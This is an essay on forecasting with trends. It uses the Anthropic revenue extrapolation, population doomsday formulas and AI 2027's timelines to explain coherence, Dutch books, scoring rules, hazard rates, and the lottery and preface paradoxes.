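In *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, Patrick Suppes (1966) doubted that people need a rule telling them to use all their evidence, since they forecast the weather and catch balls without listing theirs, and deductive logic has no such requirement. Hempel answered that deduction meets the requirement automatically, because extra premises can't undo a valid proof. Suppes considered a man who is between 50 and 60 years old, which gives him one probability of living another fifteen years, and also between 55 and 65, which gives him a lower one. Each probability is conditional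 on one fact about his age, and the paradox arises when people leave out that condition. Someone who is certain of both facts and has coherent probabilities can't end up with two different figures for his survival.

For trends, the two approaches lead to the same result. Let A be the claim that one trend continues until some date, and B the claim that another does. If they can't both continue,

P(A) + P(B) ≤ 1

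The records of trends A and B, each taken alone, might make continuation 90% likely. But if the two trends cannot both continue, a forecaster who considers both records and remains 90% sure of A can give B at most a 10% chance. She must be certain that at least one trend will break, even if neither shows any sign of slowing.

A forecaster still has to decide what else bears on the question. Coffa thinks Hempel had run into the older problem of the reference class. An aeroplane belongs to the class of all aeroplanes, which rarely crash, and perhaps also to the class of aeroplanes whose wings will fall off on the next flight. Coffa notes that Hempel soon stopped testing explanations by the rule of total evidence, which requires using everything relevant that one knows. The rule suits forecasts better, because someone explaining an event already knows that it happened and a forecaster doesn't.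 But Hempel conceded that no existing inductive logic could show which parts of a person's knowledge are irrelevant. Someone forecasting an AI company's growth therefore has to judge whether to compare it with other AI companies or with other companies of its size.

### Anthropic's revenue and the world economy

In 2026, critics of fast AI timelines pointed to a conflict of this kind. Anthropic's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $100 million in 2023 to $30 billion in spring 2026, a 300-fold increase in three years, or about 6.7-fold a year. Gross world product, the combined output of all countries, is about $111 trillion and has grown by 3 to 4% a year. The table extends both trends, using 3.5% for world product.

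| Spring of | Anthropic's annualized revenue | Gross world product | Revenue as a share of world product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $30 billion | $111 trillion | 0.03% |
| 2027 | $200 billion | $115 trillion | 0.2% |
| 2028 | $1.3 trillion | $119 trillion | 1% |
| 2029 | $9 trillion | $123 trillion | 7% |
| 2030 | $60 trillion | $127 trillion | 47% |
| 2031 | $400 trillion | $132 trillion | 306% |
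| 2032 | $2,700 trillion | $136 trillion | about 2,000% |

By 2032 one company would be taking in 2.7 quadrillion dollars a year, about 20 times what the world produces. Revenue and output aren't quite comparable, because revenue also covers the inputs a company buys, so the revenues of all companies add up to more than world product. Inflation would also raise the world figures somewhat, but neither correction comes close to a factor of 20. Anyone who accepts both records must therefore expect at least one trend to break, probably by the second half of 2030, when the company's revenue would overtake world product.

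The conflict alone doesn't show which trend will change. The critics conclude that revenue growth will slow. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy could conclude instead that world economic growth will speed up. But it would have to reach about 70% a year just for world product to equal Anthropic's extrapolated revenue in 2032.

An extra assumption can settle whether the revenue trend must end. Suppose the world economy can't grow faster than 30% a year, which is more than eight times its usual pace. If Anthropic's revenue stayed on trend, it would still overtake world product in about spring 2031, only about half a year later than in the table. On that assumption, Anthropic's revenue growth must slow by then, even if AI transforms the economy. The assumption seems safe to me.

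This still leaves nearly five years in which the slowdown could start. Anthropic's leaked projection was about $150 billion for 2029, and an analyst at the bank HSBC projected $241 billion for 2030. The extrapolation passes both figures in the first half of 2027, so these forecasters expected growth to slow long before it mathematically had to. They may have expected this too soon, since Anthropic's annualized revenue was reportedly approaching $45 billion by early May 2026, against roughly $35 billion on the extrapolated path.

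One critic offered to bet that the figure would be below $200 billion on 1 June 2027. The conflict between the two extrapolations doesn't help set odds for that bet, because $200 billion is only about 0.2% of gross world product.

People who must act now have to do more than assign probabilities. Hempel (1981), in *Turns in the Evolution of the Problem of Induction*, notes that the same weather data can give rain a probability of 0.75 and no rain 0.25 without contradiction, but that these probabilities don't determine which hypothesis to accept. He discusses the view that this also depends on how serious a mistake would be, so people should demand stronger evidence that a batch of medicine is safe than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Similarly, a bank lending to Anthropic might plan for slower revenue growth while a government prepares for a faster world economy, even if they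 agree on the probabilities.

### How far revenue would have to go

Defenders of fast timelines replied that revenue could be evidence of transformative AI, which would profoundly change the economy, long before that revenue approached gross world product. One argued that AI revenue of $10 trillion or more, still growing quickly, would be a strong sign. Another set a lower threshold. He assumed that global knowledge work is worth about $35 trillion a year and that AI is worth about six times what customers pay for it. On those assumptions, AI that replaced all knowledge work would earn about $6 trillion a year. He thought $1–3 trillion with strong growth would already be fairly strong evidence.

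On the extrapolated path, Anthropic alone would reach $1.3 trillion in 2028 and $9 trillion in 2029. A proof that the trend can't last six years doesn't show whether it will last two or three, so the reply succeeds against the collision argument. The lower threshold is less certain, because an AI system produced both estimates behind it, and a different ratio of value to revenue would change it substantially.

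The critics also asked why revenue should be evidence of general intelligence. Jersey Mike's Subs, an American sandwich chain, grew by about 16% a year from 2022 to 2025. At that rate its revenue would exceed the present output of the United States in about 60 years, but nobody takes this as evidence that the company will soon develop human-level AI. The defenders answered that language models, unlike sandwiches, become more general as they become more useful. Someone who rejects that premise can accept a very high revenue forecast and still doubt that it is strong evidence of general intelligence.

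### A formula that made population infinite

Some trends can't continue even without a second trend to collide with. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in the journal *Science*. They fitted a curve to estimates of world population over roughly two thousand years:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

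Here N is the number of people and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87 (mid-November 2026), the denominator approaches zero and N grows without limit.

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, but under hyperbolic growth each doubling takes about half as long as the one before. Counting from 1960, the first doubling would take about 34 years, the next 17 and the next 8, so infinitely many doublings would fit into 67 years. Forecasts of AI progress in which each doubling is faster than the last by a constant factor have the same problem.

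A reader in 1960 could accept the population record and agree that the formula described it well. But she could not accept the formula as a forecast for every later year, because it gave an infinite population in November 2026, which is impossible. She had to expect the population to depart from the formula by then.

| Year | Population by the formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
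| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

For thirty years there were more people than the formula predicted. But the growth rate peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2% a year and has since fallen below 1%. Since the peak, the world has added a billion people about every twelve years. Someone who checked only the total in 1990 would have thought the trend was still on course, more than two decades after the growth rate had started to fall.

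A biological limit on population growth would have brought forward the deadline for a break in the trend. On the curve, population grows at a yearly rate of 0.99/(2026.87 − t), where t is the calendar year, and this rate passes 4% in 2002. A forecaster who thought that births could never exceed deaths by more than 4% of the population a year therefore had to expect a break by 2002. That deadline was still more than thirty years after the growth rate peaked. Growth slowed mainly because women had fewer children, and nothing in the formula indicated that this would happen in the 1960s rather than the 1990s.

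### Two per cent a year for 8,200 years

Ordinary exponential growth can exceed any physical limit, even though it never reaches infinity. Holden Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* (2021) applies this to the world economy. If the economy grew by 2% a year for 8,200 years, it would reach about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its current size. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. People couldn't reach enough atoms elsewhere in time, because even light would cross only a small part of the galaxy in 8,200 years.

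Value can grow without using more atoms, since a better song needs no more material than a worse one. Karnofsky doubts that this could sustain growth through about 234 doublings of the economy. By then, a single atom would have to be worth more than everything the world now produces, and it is hard to imagine what people could do with one to make it so valuable. The argument for growth without more atoms is much stronger if growth has to last only a few more centuries.

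Karnofsky argues against the view that steady growth is normal and that only people who predict something different have to defend themselves. He argues that growth at the present rate can only be a brief period in human history, which could end in stagnation, an explosion of growth or a collapse. If growth sped up to 30% a year, the economy would reach the same impossible size sooner, in about 620 years, so the growth rate would later have to fall.

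To be consistent, a forecaster who accepts this argument must expect economic growth to slow eventually, but she can still give almost any forecast for 2035. The deadlines for Anthropic's revenue and von Foerster's formula are much closer, but they too are only the latest dates by which something must change. Population growth, for example, began to slow almost sixty years before the formula's deadline.

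## How probabilities can favour continuation each year and a break in the end

A forecaster can be confident that a trend will hold next year, expect to be just as confident a year from now, and still think it will probably break within a decade. The rules of probability determine whether these estimates are consistent.

A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the probability axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* states them for any claims A and B:

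- P(A) lies between 0 and 1.
- P(A) = 1 if A is a tautology, such as "the trend will break or it won't".
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) if A and B can't both be true.

It follows that the probabilities of a claim and its denial must add up to 1.

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey argued in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability" that these are rules of consistency, and that they extend logic from full beliefs to degrees of belief. He thought that whether a person's degrees of belief are reasonable is a separate question, and that the answer depends on how the world is.

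Ramsey mentioned only in passing that a person who breaks the rules would accept bets that are sure to lose. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti made this the centre of his theory. He defined a person's degree of belief in a claim as the price, expressed as a fraction of the stake, at which she would take either side of a bet on it. In 1937 he called degrees of belief coherent if no set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss.

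### A certain loss

Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to "the trend holds through 2030" and 40% to "the trend breaks by the end of 2030". Exactly one of these will turn out true, so her probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 120%. De Finetti's assumption implies that she considers $80 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the trend holds, and $40 a fair price for one that pays $100 if it breaks. If a bookmaker sells her both tickets at those prices, she pays $120 and collects $100 whether the trend holds or breaks, so she is certain to lose $20.

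| Her bets | Trend holds | Trend breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on holding, price $80 | +$20 | −$80 |
| Ticket on a break, price $40 | −$40 | +$60 |
| Total | −$20 | −$20 |

She has paid $120 for a guaranteed $100. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. If her two probabilities had added up to only 80%, the bookmaker would have bought both tickets from her for $80 and collected $100. In 1955 John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that if a person's prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss.

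Few forecasters would make such an obvious mistake. It is easier to go wrong when adding up several years. Suppose she gives 90% to the trend holding next year, 90% to its holding the year after if it holds next year, and also 90% to its holding for both years. Each number looks sensible alone, but the last one should be 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. The bookmaker can exploit the gap with three deals, all at her own prices:

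- He sells her, for $90, a ticket that pays $100 if the trend holds for both years.
- He buys from her, for $81, a ticket that pays $90 if the trend holds next year.
- They agree that if it does hold next year, he will then pay her $90 for a ticket that pays $100 if it holds for the second year too.

He starts $9 ahead. If the trend breaks next year, no ticket pays and the third deal lapses. If it holds, he collects $90 and spends it on the last ticket. If it then holds again, they owe each other $100, and if it breaks, neither owes the other anything. She loses $9 in every case.

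Her forecasts for single years and for longer periods therefore have to come from one distribution. Vovk (2023), in *The diachronic Bayesian*, states the general requirement that a forecaster's beliefs about future observations form a single probability measure on the possible sequences of observations.

### Accuracy instead of money

The forecaster can avoid all these losses by refusing to bet. The philosopher Alan Hájek has also pointed out that incoherent prices allow a sure gain as well as a sure loss. If someone bought both original tickets from her at $80 and $40, she would take in $120 and pay out $100.

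A forecaster can also be incoherent without being careless. If she gives 90% to each of two incompatible trends, she would pay $180 for two tickets that each pay $100 if their trend continues, though at most one can pay. But she may not have worked out that the trends can't both continue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that coherence requires certainty about complicated logical truths, even from people who have good reason to be unsure of them.

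Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, objects that betting arguments show at most that incoherence is imprudent. The forecaster might lose money by betting on her opinions, but that doesn't explain what is wrong with them as opinions about the trend.

One reply is that the bets only reveal an existing fault. David Christensen's *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* compares believing P while disbelieving "P or Q" with being more confident of P than of "P or Q". Both seem irrational in much the same way. A forecaster who was more confident of a break in 2028 than of a break in 2028 or 2029 would be making the second mistake, whether or not anyone offered her a bet. The comparison is convincing here, but it doesn't show that probabilities have to add up exactly.

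Joyce's own argument is based on accuracy instead of money. A full belief is either right or wrong, but a degree of belief can be closer to the truth or further from it. One common measure of this closeness is the Brier score, proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. It counts a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, and averages the squared differences between these values and the forecaster's probabilities, so a lower score means greater accuracy.

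| Holds / breaks | Score if the trend holds | Score if it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| 80% / 40% | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 70% / 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 80% / 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 |

The forecast of 70% and 30% is more accurate than the incoherent one whatever happens, and the forecaster can know this today without knowing anything about the trend. Joyce's example, a forecast of 60% and 20%, errs in the opposite direction, and 70% and 30% beats it by the same margin.

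The table also shows that she can learn little about the trend from the argument. Correcting her numbers to 80% and 20% would make her forecast better than before if the trend holds and worse if it breaks. Only coherent forecasts that give continuation a probability between about 68% and 71% do better than her old one in both cases. But 70% isn't necessarily the right probability, since her evidence might support 20% or 95%.

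De Finetti had already proved that, under scores like Brier's, every incoherent forecast is beaten in every possible case by some coherent one. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007), by Joel Predd and his co-authors, extends this result to all continuous, proper scores. A score is proper if a person gets the best score she can expect exactly when she reports her real probability. The paper also shows that, under these scores, no forecast beats a coherent one in every possible case. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) drops the 2007 paper's assumption that the total score is a sum of separate scores for each claim.

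The restriction to proper scores matters. If the score averaged the absolute differences instead of the squared ones, 80% and 40% would score 0.3 when the trend held and 0.7 when it broke, the same as 70% and 30%. No coherent forecast could do better in both cases, because the two scores of any forecast would add up to 1.

Defenders of the accuracy argument reject this score because it rewards exaggeration. A person who is 70% confident that the trend will hold would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70%, but only 0.30 for reporting 100%. Pruss (2022) observes in *The Dialectics of Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism* that arguments of this kind always assume that the score is proper. A sceptic can reply that a rule chosen because it suits people with coherent probabilities is not a neutral test of whether people should have them. This seems a fair objection to the argument as a proof.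 It matters less to a forecaster who knows that she will be graded with the Brier score, because an incoherent set of forecasts is then certain to score worse than some coherent set.

### A small risk every year

The hazard forecaster from the opening example gives the trend a 10% chance of breaking in each year that it reaches. Let h be this hazard and S(n) the probability that the trend holds for n years. To last n years, it must last n − 1 years and then survive one more, so

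S(n) = S(n − 1) × (1 − h), and therefore S(n) = (1 − h)ⁿ

The probability that the trend breaks in exactly the nth year is h(1 − h)ⁿ⁻¹, because it must first survive n − 1 years.

| Year | Chance of a break in that year, seen from today | Chance that the trend has held so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 9.0% | 81.0% |
| 3 | 8.1% | 72.9% |
| 4 | 7.3% | 65.6% |
| 5 | 6.6% | 59.0% |
| 6 | 5.9% | 53.1% |
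| 7 | 5.3% | 47.8% |

If a trend has a 90% chance of holding each year, the chance of a break within seven years is 52.2%. A forecaster can therefore expect the trend to last until next December and still think it will probably break within seven years.

If a trend has the same chance h of breaking each year, its chance of survival falls to one half after ln 0.5 / ln(1 − h) years. That is 13.5 years when h is 5%, 6.6 years at 10% and 3.1 years at 20%. A forecaster who thinks the trend will probably last twenty years therefore can't consistently give it a 10% chance of breaking each year. The trend would last longer than these figures imply if h fell with age, as Lindy's law suggests.

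### The likeliest history and the median

The trend could break in any one of the seven years or not at all, which makes eight possible histories. The history with no break has a probability of 47.8%, and none of the others exceeds 10%. It is by far the most likely single history, even though the trend is more likely than not to break within the seven years.

The mode is the most probable item on a list, so it depends on how the forecaster draws up her list, even when the hazard is the same. If she combines the seven histories with a break into one, "a break within seven years" becomes the mode. If she lists only the years in which the trend could break, with no cut-off, the mode is next year, at 10%. The median, the point with half the probability on each side, is then the seventh year, and the average is the tenth.

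If a trend has a 90% chance of continuing each year, a scenario writer who always chooses what is most likely to happen next will never include a break. After fifty years, the resulting scenario has a probability of about 0.5%, although each year's step was the best guess.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by a group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, is the best-known scenario that readers have mistaken for a median forecast. In the story, AI systems become good enough at programming in 2027 to speed up AI research, and AI passes the human level in the middle of that year. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, explained the date in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. When the project began, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median for this "intelligence explosion". By publication his median had moved to 2028, but the group kept 2027 because it was still his modal year and the scenario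 would have been annoying to change. Other members had later medians. Alexander suggested treating the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, which leaves about a one in five chance that events move faster.

The mode, or likeliest year, for AI's arrival can easily come before the median, because AI can't arrive earlier than today but could be delayed by decades. Suppose a forecaster in April 2025 gave 13% to arrival before 2027, 20% to 2027, 17% to 2028 and 50% to later years or never, with no later year above 11%. These numbers are invented, but they have that skew towards later years. The likeliest year is 2027, the median is the end of 2028, and the forecaster is 67% confident that AI will not arrive by the end of 2027.

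In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, objects that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror missed this distinction by comparing the old modal year with newer median forecasts. Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, a delay of about two and a half years. Measured from the scenario's 2027, the delay looks about a year longer. The newspapers were right that his forecast had moved later, and the group admits that it hadn't reported its old medians very prominently.

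The group's defence is sound, but it makes the scenario harder to test. Eli Lifland, another of its authors, described 2027 more loosely in *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, saying that everyone on the team considered it one of the most likely years, or close to the modal year. A 2027 without an intelligence explosion won't refute that claim, since Kokotajlo already thought a later date more likely than not. Critics would do better to test the medians and the spread around them.

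Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reports an estimate from Kokotajlo's group that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. If that pace held, events would reach the scenario's mid-2027 point between about October 2027 and the summer of 2028, close to Kokotajlo's original median. Revenue has been higher than in the scenario. In September 2026, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, compared with $38 billion for the scenario's leading AI company. This is still a weak test, because most of the scenario's acceleration comes in 2027.

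### When the median falls below the trend

A forecaster who is unsure whether a trend will continue can combine both possibilities into a single distribution, called a mixture. If w is her probability that the trend continues, then for any value x of the quantity,

P(x) = w × P(x if the trend continues) + (1 − w) × P(x if it breaks)

The quantity the hazard forecaster is predicting was 128 in December 2025 and had been doubling every year. Suppose she also thinks it would stay flat after a break.

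| December | Trend line | Chance of still being on it | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 1,024 | 72.9% | 1,024 | 824 |
| 2031 | 8,192 | 53.1% | 8,192 | 4,882 |
| 2032 | 16,384 | 47.8% | 8,192 | 8,800 |
| 2035 | 131,072 | 34.9% | 8,192 | 51,399 |

For December 2032, she gives 47.8% to the trend value of 16,384, 5.3% to 8,192 (the value if only the last doubling fails), and 46.9% to lower values. Her median is therefore 8,192, half the trend value.

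Her median follows the trend line exactly until 2031 and then stays flat forever, because the accumulated risk of a break passes one half in 2032. Nothing else about that year is special, and she gives a break in 2032 a chance of only 5.3%. On a chart, though, her median would look just like a prediction that growth will stop after December 2031.

The median falls below the trend line only because she expects a break to be downward. If upward and downward breaks were equally likely each year, her median would stay on the trend line, because values above the line and values below it would each have at most a 50% chance. By 2035 the average is more than six times the median, because there is still about a one-in-three chance of a very large number.

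Mixtures also arise when a forecaster doesn't know which of two past trends will continue. At the end of 2026, the best time horizon would be about 16 hours at the old pace and about 40 hours with four-month doubling. If a forecaster thought the two equally likely and ignored the noise around them, half her probability would lie on each side of any number between 16 and 40. She could report a median of 25 hours without believing in a trend that leads to 25 hours. Ajeya Cotra's median of 24 hours was a compromise of this sort.

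Todd was in the same position. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the faster and slower trends. In August 2025 he predicted that AI systems would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He did better on METR's 80% time horizon, predicting six hours by the end of 2026 when most forecasters expected three. AI systems had already reached three hours in April.

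Looking back, Todd says that the faster trend continued and that he hadn't given enough weight to further acceleration. He also thinks he misread how benchmark scores rise, since going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. These are mistakes about how likely outcomes were, and someone with coherent probabilities could have made all of them. His misses also count for less than the same number of independent ones, because many of his forecasts depended on whether the faster pace would last.

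### Coherent for no reason

The rules of probability don't restrict where the hazard forecaster gets her 10%. Suppose someone, for no reason, gives 100% to the trend breaking tomorrow and 0% to everything else. Her probabilities obey the axioms, so no bookmaker can guarantee himself a profit from her. No other forecast can beat hers in every case, because she will get a perfect score if the trend breaks tomorrow.

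Being certain that the trend will break does create a different problem, because she would then pay $100 for a ticket that pays $100 if it breaks. She could lose money on that bet but couldn't gain any. Some philosophers therefore add a rule against being certain about matters of fact. She can satisfy this rule by lowering her probability to 99%, but that forecast is hardly more sensible.

Vovk's *Logic of subjective probability* (2023) accepts this limit, since coherence alone does not connect forecasts to reality. Vovk proposes testing a forecaster by having a sceptic bet against her at her own odds, without risking more than his starting money. If she gives a 99% chance that the trend will break tomorrow, the sceptic can pay $1 for a ticket that pays $100 if it continues. If it does, he has multiplied his money by a hundred, which is strong evidence against her odds. But this evidence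 comes too late for anyone who had to decide today whether to believe her.

We can apply Ramsey's standard for reasonable belief before that one result is known, because the standard is for judging the habit that produced the belief. He wrote that if someone habitually judges toadstools by their colour, her best degree of belief that a yellow one is unwholesome is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. By this standard, the person who wakes up certain of a break does very badly. If she made the same prediction every morning about a trend that lasted another five years, she would be wrong more than 1,800 times, even though her probabilities added up to 100% each time.

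## Believing in a trend while expecting it to fail

Most people forecast by simply believing that a trend will hold next year, or that it can't last, without attaching a percentage. This is called full belief. A forecaster whose probabilities are coherent can still become inconsistent when she turns them into full beliefs.

Suppose the hazard forecaster, with her 10% risk of a break each year, believes anything she considers at least 90% likely. She believes that the trend won't break in 2026. She also believes that it won't break in 2027, since she gives a break in that year a 9% chance, and she has a similar belief about every later year. But over the 22 years from 2026 through 2047, the risks accumulate to a 90.2% chance of a break, so she also believes that the trend will break during that period.

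She now has 23 beliefs that can't all be true. (Her belief that the trend won't break in 2040 isn't a belief that it will still be running then. If it breaks in 2030, it can't break again in 2040. She gives it only about a 21% chance of lasting through 2040.)

### Lotteries and prefaces

The American philosopher Henry Kyburg published a puzzle of this kind in 1961. A fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and one winner, so each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. If 99.9% is enough for belief, a person should believe of each ticket that it will lose. But she also knows that one of them will win.

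The logician David Makinson introduced the preface paradox in 1965. An author has checked every statement in her new book and believes each one. But readers found mistakes in all of her many earlier books, so she writes in the preface that this one surely contains mistakes too. She seems careful and modest, yet her beliefs can't all be true.

A lottery is sure to have a winner, but a book might contain no mistakes even if its author expects some. Most trends are like the book, because they might last through any period the forecaster considers. A trend with a deadline is more like the lottery. Von Foerster's population formula gives an infinite population in November 2026, so a reader in 1960 could be certain that the population would depart from the formula before then, and still think a departure unlikely in any given year.

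The two puzzles also differ in the evidence behind each belief. The ticket holder has the same evidence about every lottery ticket, but the author has a separate source for each statement. A forecaster who has only a hazard rate is like the ticket holder. If she knows that the spending behind a trend is already under contract for 2026 and 2027, her beliefs about those two years are more like the author's.

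### Which premise to give up

Three premises lead to the paradox:

- Threshold: a person should believe a claim exactly when its probability reaches some fixed level below 100%.
- Closure under conjunction: if she believes A and believes B, she should also believe "A and B".
- Consistency: all her beliefs should be able to be true together.

By the threshold, the hazard forecaster believes of each of the 22 years from 2026 to 2047 that the trend will not break that year. By closure, she should also believe that it will not break at any time in that period. But she considers that only 9.8% likely, so by the threshold she already believes that it will break. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* describes how riddles like this prompt people to correct at least one deep error, but philosophers disagree about where the error is.

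Kyburg gave up closure. The hazard forecaster is 90% confident of no break in 2026 and 91% confident of no break in 2027, but only 81% confident of no break in either year. On Kyburg's view, she should believe the first two claims and not the third. Her 23 beliefs still can't all be true, so he also had to weaken consistency. He ruled out believing a contradiction but allowed a long list of beliefs that conflict only when all of them are combined.

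This is a problem because people use their beliefs as premises. The quantity stood at 128 in December 2025, so if the trend breaks in neither 2026 nor 2027, it will reach 512 in December 2027. The forecaster believes that the trend won't break in 2026 and believes the same of 2027, but she can't conclude that the quantity will reach 512. In *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012), Makinson also treats conjunction as unreliable, but partly restores it as a "lossy" rule. For probabilities, the loss is easy to limit, because the chance that a combined claim is false can't exceed the sum of the chances that its parts are false. Here the parts have a 10% and a 9% chance of being false, so the combination has at most a 19% chance. A forecaster who keeps track of this sum can safely combine a few beliefs.

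The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb keeps closure and consistency, and lets the threshold depend on the context. *The Stability Theory of Belief* (2014) gives his account. The forecaster starts with a list of possible histories and picks out a strongest belief, B, from which all her other beliefs follow. B must be stable, which means that it stays more likely than not whatever she might learn, provided that what she learns is compatible with B:

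P(B | E) > ½ for every E compatible with B

The hardest test is learning that either one particular history in B is true or B is false. So B passes if each history in B is more probable than all the histories outside it combined. Her threshold for belief is then the probability of B.

The table applies this to the hazard forecaster, with lists that cover different numbers of years.

| Years on the list | Chance that the trend holds throughout | The most she can believe |
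|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | No break |
| 3 | 72.9% | No break in any of the three years |
| 6 | 53.1% | No break in any of the six years |
| 7 | 47.8% | No break in the seventh year |

With six years on the list, she can believe that the trend will survive all of them, because the probability of that is 53.1%, compared with 46.9% for all the other histories together. With seven years, that belief fails the test. Apart from what she is already certain of, the only belief that passes is that the trend won't break in exactly the seventh year. This raises her threshold to 94.7%, so she can no longer believe that the trend will hold next year, even though she is still 90% confident that it will.

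Leitgeb's theory removes the paradox, but on the 22-year list the forecaster loses nearly all her beliefs about single years, as well as her belief that a break will come. It seems odd that someone who has just said the trend will hold next year should have to take it back because a colleague asks about the six years after that. *The Stability Theory of Belief* treats belief as relative to a context, so this isn't an oversight. A forecaster who uses the theory therefore has to say which period she is considering before she says what she believes.

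Other philosophers drop the threshold and say that a high probability alone is never enough for belief. A ticket holder shouldn't believe that her ticket has lost just because the odds against it are 1,000 to 1, but she may believe it after reading the result in a newspaper, even if newspapers misprint more than one result in a thousand. On this view, the hazard forecaster, who has only her 10% to go on, should report it and hold no belief about whether the trend will end next year.

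This deals with the lottery better than with the preface. Alex Worsnip, in *Evidence-Coherence Conflicts Revisited*, grants that belief may require something more than high probability, but asks us to imagine a long list of claims that all meet the extra requirement, whatever it is. If people can reasonably believe some things they aren't certain of, each claim can carry a small risk of being false, and over a long enough list the risks add up. A forecaster with separate good evidence about each of 22 years would therefore face the paradox again.

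I think Kyburg's answer suits forecasters best. With it, a forecaster's belief about next year doesn't depend on how many later years she has considered, and when she needs to combine several beliefs, she can go back to the probabilities.

### How many beliefs the excuse requires

Even if a careful author can reasonably hold beliefs that can't all be true, the same defense works for a forecaster only when her inconsistency involves many beliefs. When a set of beliefs can't all be true, at least one must be false, so their chances of being false must add up to at least 100%. If she believes only what is at least 90% likely, each belief contributes at most 10%, so the set must contain at least ten beliefs. With a threshold of 99%, it must contain at least a hundred.

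Suppose a sceptic believes that growth will continue at the present rate through 2028, and also that it will slow in 2027. These beliefs can't both be true, so their chances of being false add up to at least 100%, and one of them is at least 50% likely to be false. She can't appeal to the preface paradox, because no reasonable probability threshold for belief would let her hold both.

Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson proposed in 2015 that people should judge full beliefs by their accuracy as a set, rather than by whether they could all be true. Under one simple scoring rule, a forecaster gains one point for each true belief, loses nine for each false one, and gets zero for any claim she has no belief about. A belief then raises her expected score only if it is more than 90% likely to be true, and leaves it unchanged at exactly 90%.

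| What the forecaster believes | Score if the trend breaks in 2027 | Score if it breaks in 2028 | Score if it lasts beyond 2047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 23 beliefs of the hazard forecaster | +13 | +13 | +13 |
| "It will hold through 2028" and "It will break in 2027" | −8 | −18 | −8 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Exactly one of the 23 beliefs is false, whatever happens. If the trend breaks in 2027, for example, she is wrong only about 2027. If it lasts beyond 2047, she is wrong only in believing that it would break by then. She knows in advance that one belief will be false, but no other set of beliefs on these questions would score at least as well in every case and better in some. The person with two conflicting beliefs, however, would have scored better in every case by believing nothing.

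The choice of a nine-point penalty matters. With a one-point penalty, someone who believed both that a coin would land heads and that it would land tails would always score zero, the same as someone with no opinion. The scoring rule therefore doesn't replace the threshold, because anyone who uses it must first decide how bad a false belief is.

### Adopting an extrapolation without believing it

A forecaster accused of inconsistent beliefs can also reply that they accept one of the claims without believing it. In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), the Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described belief as a disposition to feel that something is true, and acceptance as a policy of using it as a premise. People can choose what they accept but not what they believe. During a trial, for example, a defence lawyer may accept that her client is innocent, whatever she believes.

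Suppose a team that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities had to decide, at the start of 2026, whether to prepare tasks that take people 40 hours, the horizon that four-month doubling implied for the end of the year. Preparing the tasks costs $2 million. If AI systems reach that horizon and the team isn't ready, rushing the work will cost $10 million. A manager who gives the trend only a 40% chance of lasting the year should still prepare, because waiting has an expected cost of $4 million. She can adopt the extrapolation for this plan without contradicting her belief that it will probably fail.

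Cohen thought that closure applies to acceptance but not to belief. Someone who accepts a set of premises is committed to using what follows from them. So the manager can't, in the same plan, hire staff assuming that horizons will reach 40 hours and buy computers assuming that horizons will stay at 16. She can use a different assumption in a different plan, where mistakes have different consequences.

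The philosopher Bas van Fraassen uses the word "accept" differently, but his sense doesn't help the forecaster. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), he argued that scientists can accept a theory without believing in the unobservable things it describes, such as electrons. But they must believe everything it implies about what people can observe, including future observations. Next year's test results will be observable, so anyone who accepts in this sense that horizons double every four months already believes that those results will fit the trend.

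Cohen's distinction is a sound defence when the forecaster can name the decision that the assumption serves, can explain why one mistake would be worse than the other, and is willing to give her real probability when asked. The manager meets all three conditions.

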